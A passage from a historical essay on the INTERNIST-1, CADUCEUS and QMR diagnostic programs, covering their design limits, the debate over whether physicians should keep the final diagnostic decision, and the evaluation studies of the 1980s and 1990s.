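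It also had no knowledge of anatomy. In another patient, something was pressing on the stomach. A swollen pancreas and a swollen liver can both do this, but they press from different places, and the program could not tell them apart. It diagnosed liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

Two more failures arose because the program did not properly recognise severity. One involved how far a patient's potassium had fallen, and the other involved the extent of a disease that inflames blood vessels throughout the body.

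INTERNIST-1 also recorded little about the timing of symptoms. Miller illustrates this with two patients. One has acute appendicitis. The pain begins around the navel and moves to the lower right of the abdomen several hours later, and a fever follows within hours. The other has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, with longstanding pain in the lower right and fever, and only later develops pain around the navel. A physician would tell these patients apart by the order and pace of their symptoms. In INTERNIST-1 their descriptions were identical except for one entry, "abdomen pain acute" for the first and "abdomen pain chronic" for the second.

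Working on one problem area at a time also prevented the program from searching for a single process that might affect a patient's liver, kidneys and joints together. The group called this limitation "tunnel vision".

Finally, INTERNIST-1 could not explain its conclusions. MYCIN could at least display a rule, but INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases by adding up points, so a doctor who disagreed with the ranking had little reasoning to dispute.

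The group therefore kept INTERNIST-1 as a research tool. They wanted to improve it and then run a trial on new patients, comparing it with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

### CADUCEUS and the person-century

The 1982 article also proposed a remedy, which was to rebuild the knowledge base around the steps between a disease and its findings. For example, when the liver has processed bilirubin but cannot get rid of it, the pigment builds up in the blood and usually also appears in the urine. INTERNIST-1 gave a disease credit for both findings. The new knowledge base would place an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", between the two findings and the diseases that cause them, so that a disease would get credit only once, for causing that state.

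The program would have to confirm each state separately before a disease could explain the findings that state produces. The new profiles would also list predisposing factors separately from effects, so encephalopathy could no longer account for low potassium.

This was partly a return to the causal reasoning of the group's first program, which had been too slow. Miller and colleagues expected that a successor could use new methods, which Pople described the same year, to combine causal relationships into an overview of the whole patient. Pople's group worked on algorithms that could handle time, anatomy and severity. They called the new system INTERNIST-II and later CADUCEUS, after the two-snaked staff often used as a medical emblem.

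Miller (1984), in *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS*, estimated that the program would not be ready for the general medical community for five to ten years. Some of the obstacles he listed faced every program of this kind. Designers still had to find an efficient way for doctors to communicate with such a program, complete its medical knowledge, extend its reasoning beyond simple rules of thumb, and agree on how to validate it for clinical use.

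The knowledge was the hardest of these to obtain for CADUCEUS. Published reports often supplied the patient counts behind INTERNIST-1's frequencies, but CADUCEUS also needed data on when a finding appeared, how severe it became and what caused it. Miller recalls that medical articles had almost no standard way to describe the time course or severity of an illness, and that few published case series attempted it.

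Myers, who was about 70 by then, became frustrated. He remarked that he had already given a person-decade to the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base and did not have a person-century left to build the one that Pople's model required.

### Keeping the knowledge base

Miller and Myers, by contrast, left the knowledge base in its existing form. According to *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program as a Tool* (Miller and Masarie, 1989), the team had recognised by the early 1980s that the knowledge base was its most valuable product. The original aim had been to build an expert consultant, with the knowledge base as one of its parts, but the consultant was now one of several ways to use the disease profiles.

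The profiles also went out of date slowly. Miller estimates that only 1–3% of the known findings of a typical disease change each year. The signs of an untreated illness stay much the same for decades or longer, whereas the preferred drug for it may change within a few years. A group with limited staff could therefore keep diagnostic facts up to date, but could not have done so for treatments.

The knowledge base described 570 diseases in 1986 (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project*). It continued to grow, and by 1989 it described about 600 diseases and more than 4,250 findings.

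It also depended heavily on Myers's memory and standards. From 1988, contributors used a program by Dario Giuse, Nunzia Giuse and Miller that guided them through writing a profile. It stored the source of each entry and calculated a suggested frequency from the published counts. Nunzia Giuse and colleagues later tested whether other people could do the work. They gave clinical experts at seven sites the program and the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. Miller reports that the resulting profiles were remarkably similar. The test covered only one disease and supplied the literature in advance, but it suggested that trained contributors could apply Myers's method without his help.

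### Why the program's job changed

INTERNIST-1 was impractical. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time. The program ran on SUMEX-AIM, a shared research computer at Stanford, and only people whose research had support from the US National Institutes of Health could get an account, so doctors in ordinary practice could not use it.

Another objection was that INTERNIST-1 repeated work the doctor had already done, because it accepted only findings. Miller writes that project members "came to realize that pragmatically, few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities" when they met a difficult case. A doctor who is stuck may have narrowed the possibilities to two, or may suspect a rare disease and want to know how to confirm it.

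Cheaper computers made it possible to use the knowledge base as a reference work. One of Miller's jobs had been to print it for Myers each month. He transferred the files from Stanford through Carnegie Mellon University, and each printout was several hundred pages long. When the IBM personal computer appeared, he moved the files to his own machine and wrote programs to sort the profiles and display them on screen. In 1985 he and two colleagues published a system of this kind called QUICK (Quick Index to Caduceus Knowledge), which they presented as an electronic textbook of medicine.

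A faster IBM model, the PC-AT, then let Miller add diagnostic procedures like those of INTERNIST-1, and the result was QMR. Fred Masarie, a doctor who had left surgical training, volunteered soon after the project began and became an equal partner in writing the program in 1985–86. Miller now imagined computers in every clinician's office providing "diagnostic decision support for the masses".

### The "Greek Oracle" paper

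Four years later, Miller and Masarie (1990) explained their change of mind in a two-page article, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They recalled the enthusiasm of the 1970s for artificial intelligence and expert consultants in medicine. They still considered the techniques valuable, but doctors had not widely accepted diagnostic expert systems. They thought the early developers, themselves included, were partly responsible because they had adopted too ambitious a model of what a diagnostic program should do.

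The Greek Oracle model takes its name from the shrines of ancient Greece, where visitors asked questions and received answers. INTERNIST-1 closely fitted this model, in which the physician supplies the facts and the program does the reasoning and returns the diagnosis.

INTERNIST-1 was nevertheless an advisory system. It never ran autonomously in patient care, and its builders had not proposed that it should. The 1982 article states that they designed it "to aid the physician with the patient's workup" and places it among computer tools for extending a physician's capabilities. The group thought that physicians' assistants, rural clinics, military medicine and space travel might benefit from it one day, but the main intended user was a skilled internist. Physicians had therefore kept the authority to treat patients all along, and QMR returned to them much of the reasoning that comes before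 a decision, as the table shows.

| Task | INTERNIST-1 | QMR, in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which problem to work on | Program | Physician |
| Suggest possible diseases | Program | Physician or program |
| Choose the next question or test | Program | Physician, with suggestions from the program |
| Judge when the evidence is sufficient | Program | Physician |
| Decide what to do for the patient | Physician | Physician |

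The article's explanation for the poor acceptance of expert systems is plausible, but the history of INTERNIST-1 cannot confirm it. Doctors also lacked access to the program, it took more than an hour to use, and its own builders considered it unreliable. Any one of these would have kept it out of practice, whether the doctor or the program did the reasoning. QMR changed the computer, the speed and the physician's role at once, so even great popularity would not have shown which change mattered. The point about wasted knowledge is stronger because it does not depend on why doctors stayed away. A program that cannot accept a doctor's hypothesis makes no use of it. According to Miller, the idea that the intelligent clinician was the most important component of the process was central to QMR. Whether a physician ought to remain in charge for philosophical or legal reasons is a separate question.

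### QMR as an electronic textbook

QMR began with a new question about how a program with an authoritative knowledge base could help with the diagnostic problems that clinicians commonly meet. In response, its developers built a toolkit with three levels. The user chose the tool, and each tool was meant to work in seconds or a few minutes.

At the first level, QMR simply displayed parts of the knowledge base in a useful order. Miller gives four questions that it could answer:

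- What are the most common findings of acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder?
- Which findings from the history and examination do most to confirm a suspicion of lupus?
- Which diseases predispose to a heart attack?
- Which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of acute gout?

The information was already in INTERNIST-1's frequencies, evoking strengths and links. To find diseases that resemble gout, the program can compare profiles.

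QMR could rearrange the facts about a disease to suit the question, whereas a printed textbook fixes them in one order. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, loss of appetite has a frequency of 4, so it comes near the top of a list of common findings. Its evoking strength is 0, so it comes at the bottom of a list of findings that would help to confirm the disease. Mallory bodies rank higher on the second list because few findings point to the disease more strongly, although they occur in only about half of cases.

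Miller and Masarie also describe how QMR could invert the profiles to list every disease in which a given finding occurs. INTERNIST-1 had used these lists internally to generate hypotheses, and now a doctor could read them directly. By 1986 the group had given the knowledge base, in this form, to more than 20 other academic medical centres.

### Combining a few findings

The middle level handled questions that needed more than one profile to answer. Miller and Masarie compare it to a spreadsheet, since the user combines simple diagnostic ideas and sees what follows from them.

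One tool, called Relationships, took a few findings that worried the clinician and looked for the disease, or set of related diseases, that fitted them best. In Miller's example, the user enters four:

1. fever
2. a particular heart murmur
3. a slightly enlarged spleen
4. a hematocrit below 35, which means that red cells make up less than 35% of the blood

QMR quickly returned a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining and valves, came first. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukaemia.

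Another entry proposed rheumatoid arthritis complicated by Felty's syndrome, which enlarges the spleen, and by the anaemia that often accompanies chronic disease. INTERNIST-1 could reach such a combination only one disease at a time. Relationships, by contrast, assessed linked diseases together from the start, which reduced the narrow focus that the 1982 test had exposed, at least for a handful of findings.

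QMR presented the 135 diseases as possibilities and left the physician to narrow them down, who might know from the patient's story that leukaemia was unlikely or that an infection would fit. The list could also remind a busy doctor of a forgotten disease, which was one of Myers's original aims. But the doctor had to notice the right entry, so a disease ranked 90th was far less useful than one ranked 3rd.

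### Criticising a doctor's diagnosis

In the tool that departed furthest from the Greek Oracle model, the physician entered a case and proposed a diagnosis. QMR compared the two and returned three ranked lists: findings that the diagnosis explained, findings expected with the diagnosis but absent in the patient, and findings not yet mentioned that would be good to check next to help confirm it. INTERNIST-1 had used much the same lists internally, but QMR showed them to the physician.

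The 1969 liver case shows what such a critique contains. If a doctor had suspected alcoholic hepatitis in that woman, her recorded findings and the printed profile of the disease would give lists like these.

| Part of the critique | Examples from the case |
|---|---|
| Present and explained | Jaundice, moderately enlarged liver, SGOT between 120 and 400, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin |
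| Expected but absent | Chronic alcoholism, fever |
| Not mentioned, worth checking | Recent drinking, tenderness over the liver, Mallory bodies in a liver sample |

The first row shows why the diagnosis is tempting. The second shows good reasons to doubt it, since most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have both of the missing findings. The third shows that the doctor can ask about recent drinking and press on the abdomen before considering a biopsy, which is invasive. The doctor might then drop the diagnosis or suspect that the woman had understated how much she drank.

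Pople had proposed this kind of criticism in 1982. Doctors could verify the findings in each list for themselves. But a critique was only as complete as the disease's profile, and a good match alone could not rule out that another disease fitted better.

### Complications and simulated patients

Another tool helped doctors with patients whose diagnosis was already known. The user entered a disease, and QMR followed the disease's links to the disorders it can lead to and listed the findings that best reveal them. For diabetes, the list included signs of damage to the retina, protein in the urine as a sign of kidney damage, and findings of coronary artery disease. QMR thus used the links that had earned diseases bonus points in INTERNIST-1 to remind doctors what to look for before a complication was obvious.

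The case simulator randomly generated a roughly realistic patient for a trainee to diagnose. It did not use real patient records and could produce as many cases as a class needed. Miller and R. C. Parker later added causal knowledge to the knowledge base to create simulated patients. The project thus gained some of the deeper knowledge that CADUCEUS had required, but used it for teaching.

Myers had seen early on that the knowledge base was useful for teaching. Students who watched a consultation often wondered why the program had asked a particular question, and they could look up the answer there. He thought that practising clinicians also benefited from the profiles, and that years of work on the two programs had changed his own habits of diagnosis. Miller and Masarie report an enthusiastic response to QMR from students and hospital trainees at several sites, but this does not show that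 they diagnosed better with it.

### Full case analysis

The third level was an expert consultant like INTERNIST-1. The user could enter a complete case and have the program analyse it. QMR therefore kept the oracle as one option among several, for when the doctor wanted a full analysis. This level was among the last parts to be finished. In 1986 the group's main remaining programming task was the part that asked the user questions.

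QMR made it easier to enter a case. A user could type "PAI ABD RUQ" instead of the full "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT", and the program would recognise the phrase. Someone still had to decide which findings mattered and which term described each one, and two doctors with the same patient might decide differently.

QMR's greatest limits came from the decision to preserve INTERNIST-1's knowledge base. The disease profiles still recorded little about when findings appear, and in 1987 Myers acknowledged that QMR had not solved the problem of time. QMR would have distinguished the two patients with abdominal pain little better than INTERNIST-1 had. The physician using it, however, knew where the pain had begun and how long it had lasted, and could discard a suggestion that did not fit. QMR depended on that knowledge, so a user who did not notice a mismatch had no protection against it.

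## Should the physician stay in charge? The arguments since 1985

The case for QMR was the practical one that a doctor's knowledge is too useful to waste. That leaves open who should make the final decision if a program ever diagnoses better than the doctor. In 1990 the philosopher James Mazoué argued that the physician should not. Miller replied by defending the "standard view" that diagnostic programs can help human diagnosticians but cannot replace them.

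Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, later condensed the view: because specially trained people remain, "so far", best able to care for other people, software should not overrule a human decision. That premise could stop being true, and they accept that claims of human superiority need continual testing. In the meantime, they would keep diagnostic programs out of any setting where a knowledgeable clinician cannot immediately override bad advice.

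### What a list of findings leaves out

Miller's central argument is that diagnosis means "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story": how the patient lived before the illness, how the illness appeared, how it has affected the patient's life, and how the patient understands it. The story continues while the doctor works, because new symptoms appear and the doctor may try a treatment to see whether the patient responds in a way typical of one disease. Doctors rarely receive a ready-made list of findings to match against diseases, so a program that starts from such a list relies on someone else to have done much of this work first.

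In the 1969 liver case, the user told INTERNIST-1 that the woman was not an alcoholic, which counted against alcoholic hepatitis. Somebody had to ask her about drinking, listen to how she answered, and decide whether to believe her, but the program received only the conclusion.

Goodman and colleagues add that a clinician's job continues after the diagnosis. For example, many jurisdictions have required counselling before and after an HIV test, because a patient needs more than the result. This is a good reason to involve a person in care, but a weak reason for that person to choose the diagnosis, since doctors already explain laboratory results that they did not produce.

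The argument from the patient's story depended partly on the limits of the programs of the time. It would be weaker against a program that could interview patients in ordinary language and follow them for weeks. The remaining claim, that patients tell a trusted person things they would not tell a machine, is also a factual one, and it may be false for some subjects. Some people may find it easier, for example, to admit to a machine how much they drink.

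### Gaps that a program cannot notice

If a patient had a disease missing from INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, the program ranked the diseases it did have and might diagnose one of them. Unexplained findings could be a sign that something was wrong, but the program could not propose a disease outside its knowledge base. A physician may have recently read about the missing disease, or may at least recognise that no disease they know fits the findings.

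In June 1981, for example, doctors in Los Angeles reported *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in five young men, an infection previously seen almost only in people with a known cause of weakened immunity. A program with a good profile of the disease could have diagnosed it. But the doctors noticed that these men had no such cause, and their report became the first published description of AIDS.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described further gaps in programs that match findings with disease profiles. These programs could not recognise how a disease's signs change when the patient has another disease or has already been treated. They also could not explain their conclusions, and Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a consultant, human or machine, that could not justify its advice. But researchers were already working to remove these limits, and the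 paper described newer experimental programs that reasoned from causes and left a record that could be turned into an explanation in English.

Doctors also have gaps in their knowledge, which is why Myers started the project. The argument holds as long as the physician's gaps differ from the program's, so that each can catch some of the other's mistakes. That could remain true even of much better programs. But as a program's knowledge grows, the physician will have fewer gaps to fill and will find it harder to tell whether a strange diagnosis is correct or results from a gap in the program's knowledge.

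### Who answers for a mistake

Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it, and what legal status its advice has. The possible users they considered included physicians, nurses, students, patients and insurance evaluators. The choice of user affects the legal question because a licensed physician can reject a bad suggestion before it reaches the patient, a protection that is missing when patients buy a program and follow its personal advice themselves.

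American law offered two ways to assign liability for an injury caused by a program. Under negligence, the patient must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. A diagnostic program resembled a product because a company could sell copies of it, and a service because it gave advice about an individual. Legal commentators expected courts to apply negligence in most cases, as they did in malpractice suits. Negligence was easy to apply when a physician made the final decision, because courts already knew how to judge a doctor's care.

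Goodman and colleagues also point out that states license clinicians, not algorithms, to practise medicine. This explains why the existing rules required a physician to be in charge, but it doesn't show that the rules are right, since a legislature could change them to license a program.

The legal argument rests on a moral one, that a patient is owed someone who will answer for the decision. Graber and Bailey (2016), in *The wizard behind the curtain*, accept that duty but deny that it falls on the physician alone. They compare a diagnostic program with a human consultant, who is responsible for the accuracy of an opinion even though the treating physician may reject it. The two share the blame if they agree on a bad course, but the blame falls on the physician if he or she rejects the advice and the patient suffers. By analogy, the people who design a program's reasoning owe something to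 the patients it affects, even when a physician makes the final decision.

Graber and Bailey's strongest example is that some implanted heart devices detect a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock. Patients accept these devices even though no physician approves each shock. The program determines how long the rhythm must last first, and Graber and Bailey cite a 2013 study in which a longer wait led to fewer inappropriate shocks.

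Responsibility therefore requires identifiable people with a duty to the patient, but they need not decide every case. Giving physicians the last word can even obscure responsibility if they take the blame for advice they had no practical way to check. Graber and Bailey think that a program with fully open reasoning would reduce its designers' share of the responsibility but not remove it. They also want doctors to tell patients when software contributes to a diagnosis, because patients choose doctors whose judgement they trust. This principle applies to both advisory and autonomous systems.

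### Mazoué's reply to the standard view

Mazoué began with the many kinds of error that human diagnosticians make. He thought that programs had improved enough by 1990 to justify considering a reversal of roles, which he called "human-assisted computer diagnosis". In the key step of his argument, he separates collecting data about a patient from working out what the data mean. A person may have to take the history and feel the abdomen, but that doesn't mean the same person must draw the conclusion. If a program draws it more accurately, then letting the physician overrule the program will deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis.

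Miller rejected both the separation and the optimism about programs. He thought that efficient diagnosis takes a broad knowledge of people as well as of disease, and that no existing program was reliable enough to replace a doctor. He was right about the programs of the time, as the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 had shown. But Mazoué's main claim is about what should happen if programs become better, so the failings of programs in 1990 could postpone the conclusion without refuting it.

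INTERNIST-1 lends some support to Mazoué's argument for separating the tasks, because the program's reasoning guided the questions while a person collected the answers. But a doctor in the room may notice things nobody asked about, such as a patient wincing as she sits down or her son answering every question for her. Dividing the work loses little if the person collecting the data can report such observations and the program can use them, though the programs of the 1980s mostly could not use them.

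Both arguments appeal to the patient's interest, so much of the dispute is about facts. A defender of the standard view could go further and claim that patients have a right to a human decision even when it is less accurate. Better software could not refute this, because it is a claim of principle. But the claim would be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor had discarded the correct diagnosis.

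### Formulas against clinical judgement

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with calculation long before INTERNIST-1. In 1954 Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula for the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. The formula was at least as accurate in all but one.

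The evidence grew over the next half-century. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies and found that formal methods were almost always equal or superior to informal judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formal methods were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%. In many studies, the two were about equally accurate.

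One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas a clinician may weigh the same facts differently on a busy afternoon or give too much weight to one memorable patient.

These results seriously weaken the claim that human thinking is inherently better suited to diagnosis, but they apply to only one of Mazoué's two tasks. The studies compared ways of combining data that somebody had already collected, so they could not show that a machine would have collected the right data. Grove and colleagues did find that clinicians performed relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the expectation that the patient's own account gives human judgement the advantage.

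The results also do not transfer easily to a program like INTERNIST-1. A typical formula answers one narrow question, with weights calculated from people whose outcomes are known. INTERNIST-1 chose among hundreds of diseases, and its evoking strengths were based largely on clinical opinion.

### The Weeds' division of labour

In 2014 Lawrence Weed, a physician known for reforming how hospitals keep medical records, and his son Lincoln made a more radical criticism of medical expertise. They argued that diagnosis fails because medicine relies on the judgement of expert physicians. A human mind can retrieve and process only so much information, and it takes shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. The Weeds thought no training could remove either limit. Several doctors who see the same patient about the same complaint will therefore collect different facts and reach different conclusions.

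For each decision, they proposed that software first assemble the possibilities and the evidence for and against each, and that the practitioner and the patient then choose among them. They did not want software that imitates experts, and they disliked the term "expert system" because it makes the expert the standard.

Their example is acute abdominal pain, which has more than 80 possible causes. Together these causes have nearly 400 findings that a practitioner can check with a history, a physical examination and simple laboratory tests. The first stage works as follows:

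1. The software specifies in advance which findings to check.
2. The practitioner records each one as present, absent or unknown.
3. The software matches the results against every cause and keeps each cause that has at least one finding present.
4. For each remaining cause, it displays the findings for and against, with comments from the medical literature.

The practitioner must not skip a finding because it seems irrelevant. If there is no time to check it, the practitioner must record it as "unknown", so that nobody later mistakes an unchecked finding for a negative one. The practitioner uses judgement only when the display is complete. Any competent person would choose a cause that clearly fits best, and if several fit, the same process guides further tests.

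The Weeds' system is still advisory, because people make the final choice, but it doesn't let a physician start from a hunch and use the program to criticise it, as QMR did. The Weeds thought that the hunch came too early, since a doctor who already suspects appendicitis will ask the questions that fit appendicitis. They also wanted to separate what medicine does not know from what a particular doctor does not know, which a doctor relying on memory can't easily tell apart.

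Human memory will always be limited, so the Weeds' account of the problem still holds. It is less clear that their remedy would work. At ten seconds each, 400 findings would take 67 minutes, about as long as a consultation with INTERNIST-1, although some would not apply to a given patient. A rule that keeps every cause with at least one matching finding will also produce long lists. The Weeds' evidence was the experience of a few practitioners who had used such tools, and the Weeds disclosed a small shareholding in a company that sold one. Their software would also have gaps, and a physician who follows a fixed list of questions may be less likely to notice them.

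### Friedman's theorem and what it leaves out

Charles Friedman, an informatics researcher, proposed a simple test for such tools in 2009. His "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. As an inequality:

performance(person + tool) > performance(person)

It is a theorem only in name, because nobody can prove it in advance for a particular tool, and it is false for a program that gives doctors no new information or leads them to abandon correct diagnoses. It is useful as a standard for evaluating tools. Investigators have to give the tool to its intended users, measure how they perform on a task, and compare that with how the same or similar people perform without it.

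The 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 did not show whether the program helped doctors, because no doctor saw its output. By Friedman's measure, a program that is worse than doctors at diagnosis can still succeed if it reminds them of diseases they had forgotten, while even a very accurate program fails if they ignore it. This measure of progress suits an advisory tool such as QMR, and Goodman and colleagues adopt it as part of the standard view.

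The inequality doesn't include the tool alone, so a trial can confirm the theorem without showing whether the physician improved on the program's results or made them worse. The comparison also keeps the person and the task the same. *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, a critical letter from 2013, quotes a later version that refers to "the same persons performing the same task unassisted". If a tool let a nurse do work that previously required a specialist, the relevant comparison would be between the nurse with the tool and the specialist.

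Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, propose that a learning health system "that continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone". Such a system would adjust how much it delegates to machines according to the risk, the complexity of the task and the results so far. They base this prediction on computers being better at finding patterns in large amounts of data and people being better at ethical reasoning, context and relationships.

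Payne and colleagues present no data, and their wording makes the claim hard to refute. If doctors with a program did worse than the program alone, a defender could reply that the collaboration was not yet optimal. Complementary strengths also do not guarantee a better joint result, because the physician has to know when to defer to the program.

### When an override helps

Suppose that a doctor working alone would diagnose 750 of 1,000 patients correctly, while program A would diagnose 800 correctly and program B 950. Suppose also that a doctor using either program corrects half of its wrong diagnoses and replaces 4% of its right ones with wrong ones.

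| Per 1,000 patients | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone, correct | 800 | 950 |
| Wrong diagnoses that the doctor corrects | 100 of 200 | 25 of 50 |
| Right diagnoses that the doctor spoils | 32 of 800 | 38 of 950 |
| Doctor with program, correct | 868 | 937 |

With program A, the doctor's overrides help. In a typical case, the program might diagnose bronchitis, but the doctor knows that the cough followed a choking fit and finds a peanut in the airway. With program B, the same doctor's overrides do harm overall. For example, the program might correctly diagnose pneumonia, but the doctor dismisses the diagnosis because the patient looks too well. Friedman's inequality holds in both cases, since 868 and 937 are both above 750. Only a comparison with the program alone shows that overriding program B reduces the number of correct diagnoses by 13.

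In general, let p be the program's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that the doctor spoils. Overriding raises accuracy if:

(1 − p) × c > p × h

With c at 50% and h at 4%, the doctor helps as long as the program's accuracy is below about 92.6%. Above that, the program makes too few errors for the doctor's corrections to outweigh the errors the doctor introduces. Real doctors' rates would vary from program to program. A better program's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the evidence, would lower c. If a doctor approves everything, c and h are both zero and accuracy is the same as the program's alone.

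A doctor may still have good reason to overrule program B. In a famous example from Meehl, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it does not include this decisive fact. Suppose a doctor has information of this kind about 40 of the 1,000 patients. Among those 40, program B is right 15 times and the doctor 30 times. If the doctor overrides the program for these patients only, the total rises from 950 to 965.

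An override rule raises accuracy when the doctor is right more often than the program in the cases the rule covers, even if the program is more accurate overall. Miller's best arguments, about the patient's story and the gaps in a knowledge base, concern cases where this is likely. They support letting doctors override the program for a stated reason more strongly than they support always giving doctors the final decision. Such a rule is hard to apply, because a doctor may mistake an ordinary detail for one that justifies an override.

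Accuracy also counts all errors equally, unlike Gorry's program. In the earlier example, a missed pneumonia carried a penalty of 100 units, and treating bronchitis as pneumonia carried a penalty of 10. If all 25 of the doctor's corrections to program B caught a missed pneumonia, they would remove 2,500 units of penalty. If all 38 diagnoses the doctor spoiled led only to needless treatment for pneumonia, they would add 380. In that case, the doctor would make the diagnoses less accurate overall but leave the patients better off.

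## What the trials of advisory programs found, 1986–1999

An advisory program can fail in three ways. Its list of possible diseases may omit the right one. The doctor may read the list and diagnose no better than before. Or the doctor may diagnose better but the patient may not benefit, for instance because the treatment would have been the same. A process measure records what clinicians do, such as how well they diagnose, and a patient outcome is what happens to the patient. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often tested whether the lists included the right disease, but only occasionally whether doctors diagnosed better with them. The largest study of patient outcomes was of a program that dealt only with abdominal pain.

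Miller divides such tests into "in vitro" studies, which use artificial cases or settings, and "in vivo" studies, in which clinicians use the program during actual care. He thinks in vitro tests should come first, because bad advice from an unproven program could hurt somebody. But only an in vivo study can show whether busy doctors find the advice worth the time it takes to get.

### Four programs on 105 hard cases

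By the early 1990s QMR had three main competitors in internal medicine. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' rule. DXplain, like QMR, used weights that linked findings to diseases, and doctors could reach it over a nationwide computer network, as *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* notes. Early reports were encouraging. *Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis* reported that Meditel, then new, listed the correct disease in 80 to 90% of cases, which included both clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) and newly admitted patients with undiagnosed illnesses. Nobody could compare such figures across programs because each came from a different set of patients.

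In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four programs on the same 105 difficult cases. Ten expert clinicians wrote the case summaries, basing them on real patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary each program's developer had supplied, and each program returned a ranked list of diagnoses. The experts also listed the diagnoses they thought reasonable to consider for each case.

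The four programs' scores for correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and none scored highest on every measure. The experts considered only 19 to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list relevant, or about four to seven in a list of twenty. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed.

Each program did, however, suggest about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but accepted as relevant once they saw them. This is the study's best evidence for Myers's original idea of the computer as a reminder. The evidence is modest, because "relevant" means only that a diagnosis is worth considering, and the patient may well not have it.

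Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. In the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kassirer's editorial *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994) gave the field a C.

How well a program appears to perform depends greatly on how far down its list of diagnoses a reader is willing to go. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) analysed scores for the same 105 cases, including one that gave credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. QMR placed the correct diagnosis among the first five in only 35% of the cases.

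### QMR on ordinary hospital patients

A team at Foothills Hospital in Calgary tested QMR on the kind of patients internists are consulted about. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive admissions to a teaching unit between 1991 and 1993 and selected 154 patients who had arrived with a recent, undiagnosed illness and eventually received a proven diagnosis. Two of the researchers copied out what a consultant would have known at the time of referral, leaving out the admitting doctors' impressions. Two other physicians, familiar with QMR but not expert in it, then entered the cases without knowing the diagnoses.

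| Position of the correct diagnosis | Share of the 154 cases |
|---|---|
| First on QMR's list | 23% |
| Among the first five | 40% for one physician, 36% for the other |
| Anywhere on the list | 65% |
| Somewhere in the knowledge base | 89% |

The missing profiles account for only part of the failure. Excluding patients whose diseases had no profile in QMR raised the top-five figures to 45% and 41%. In roughly a quarter of all the patients, QMR had a profile of the disease but did not list it.

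In the individual cases, QMR did better when the findings were unusual and pointed to few diseases. A 75-year-old man, for example, had a soft mass on the chest wall, a cough, fever and hoarseness. QMR correctly ranked thoracic actinomycosis first, though many doctors would never have seen a case. A 42-year-old woman had nausea, fever, headache, aching muscles and pain low in the abdomen, all of which occur in many illnesses. QMR returned more than 200 diagnoses and ranked the correct one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, 156th.

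QMR did worst on the case of a 54-year-old man with complications of diabetes who had developed arthritis, fever and night sweats and was steadily losing consciousness. None of its 85 suggestions was the correct diagnosis, a staphylococcal infection of the blood and joints. The researchers thought a clinician would have recognised the signs of a serious infection immediately.

The researchers judged that five diagnoses are about as many as a doctor can practically investigate, and that a list of 150 could lead to needless tests. By that standard, they found QMR's effectiveness limited. The standard is a little strict, because QMR's designers expected the doctor to strike out most of a long list at a glance. The Calgary physicians also used only the first list, whereas a real user could have asked for a critique of a suspected disease or for the next question to ask. The researchers said this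 kind of use needed its own study.

An earlier test by Caratozzolo had produced a far better figure, with QMR putting the correct diagnosis in its top five for 93% of 27 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In that test the program received everything in the published case, including laboratory and other test results, some from tests that doctors order only after they begin to suspect the answer. The Calgary physicians had only the information available at referral. Myers may also have already used some of the 27 cases to find gaps in the knowledge base.

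The Calgary researchers tested usefulness better, because doctors want help early, when they have few results and many possible diagnoses, and are unlikely to consult a computer once the diagnosis is clear.

### Doctors with the program in front of them

The quality of a program's list of diagnoses did not necessarily determine whether it helped doctors, so the programs had to be tested with doctors. The Pittsburgh group took a first step in 1989, when Richard Bankowitz and colleagues published an evaluation of a prototype consultation service that used QMR for hospital patients. The service dealt with real cases, but the doctors who consulted it did not have to work the program themselves, as QMR's intended users would.

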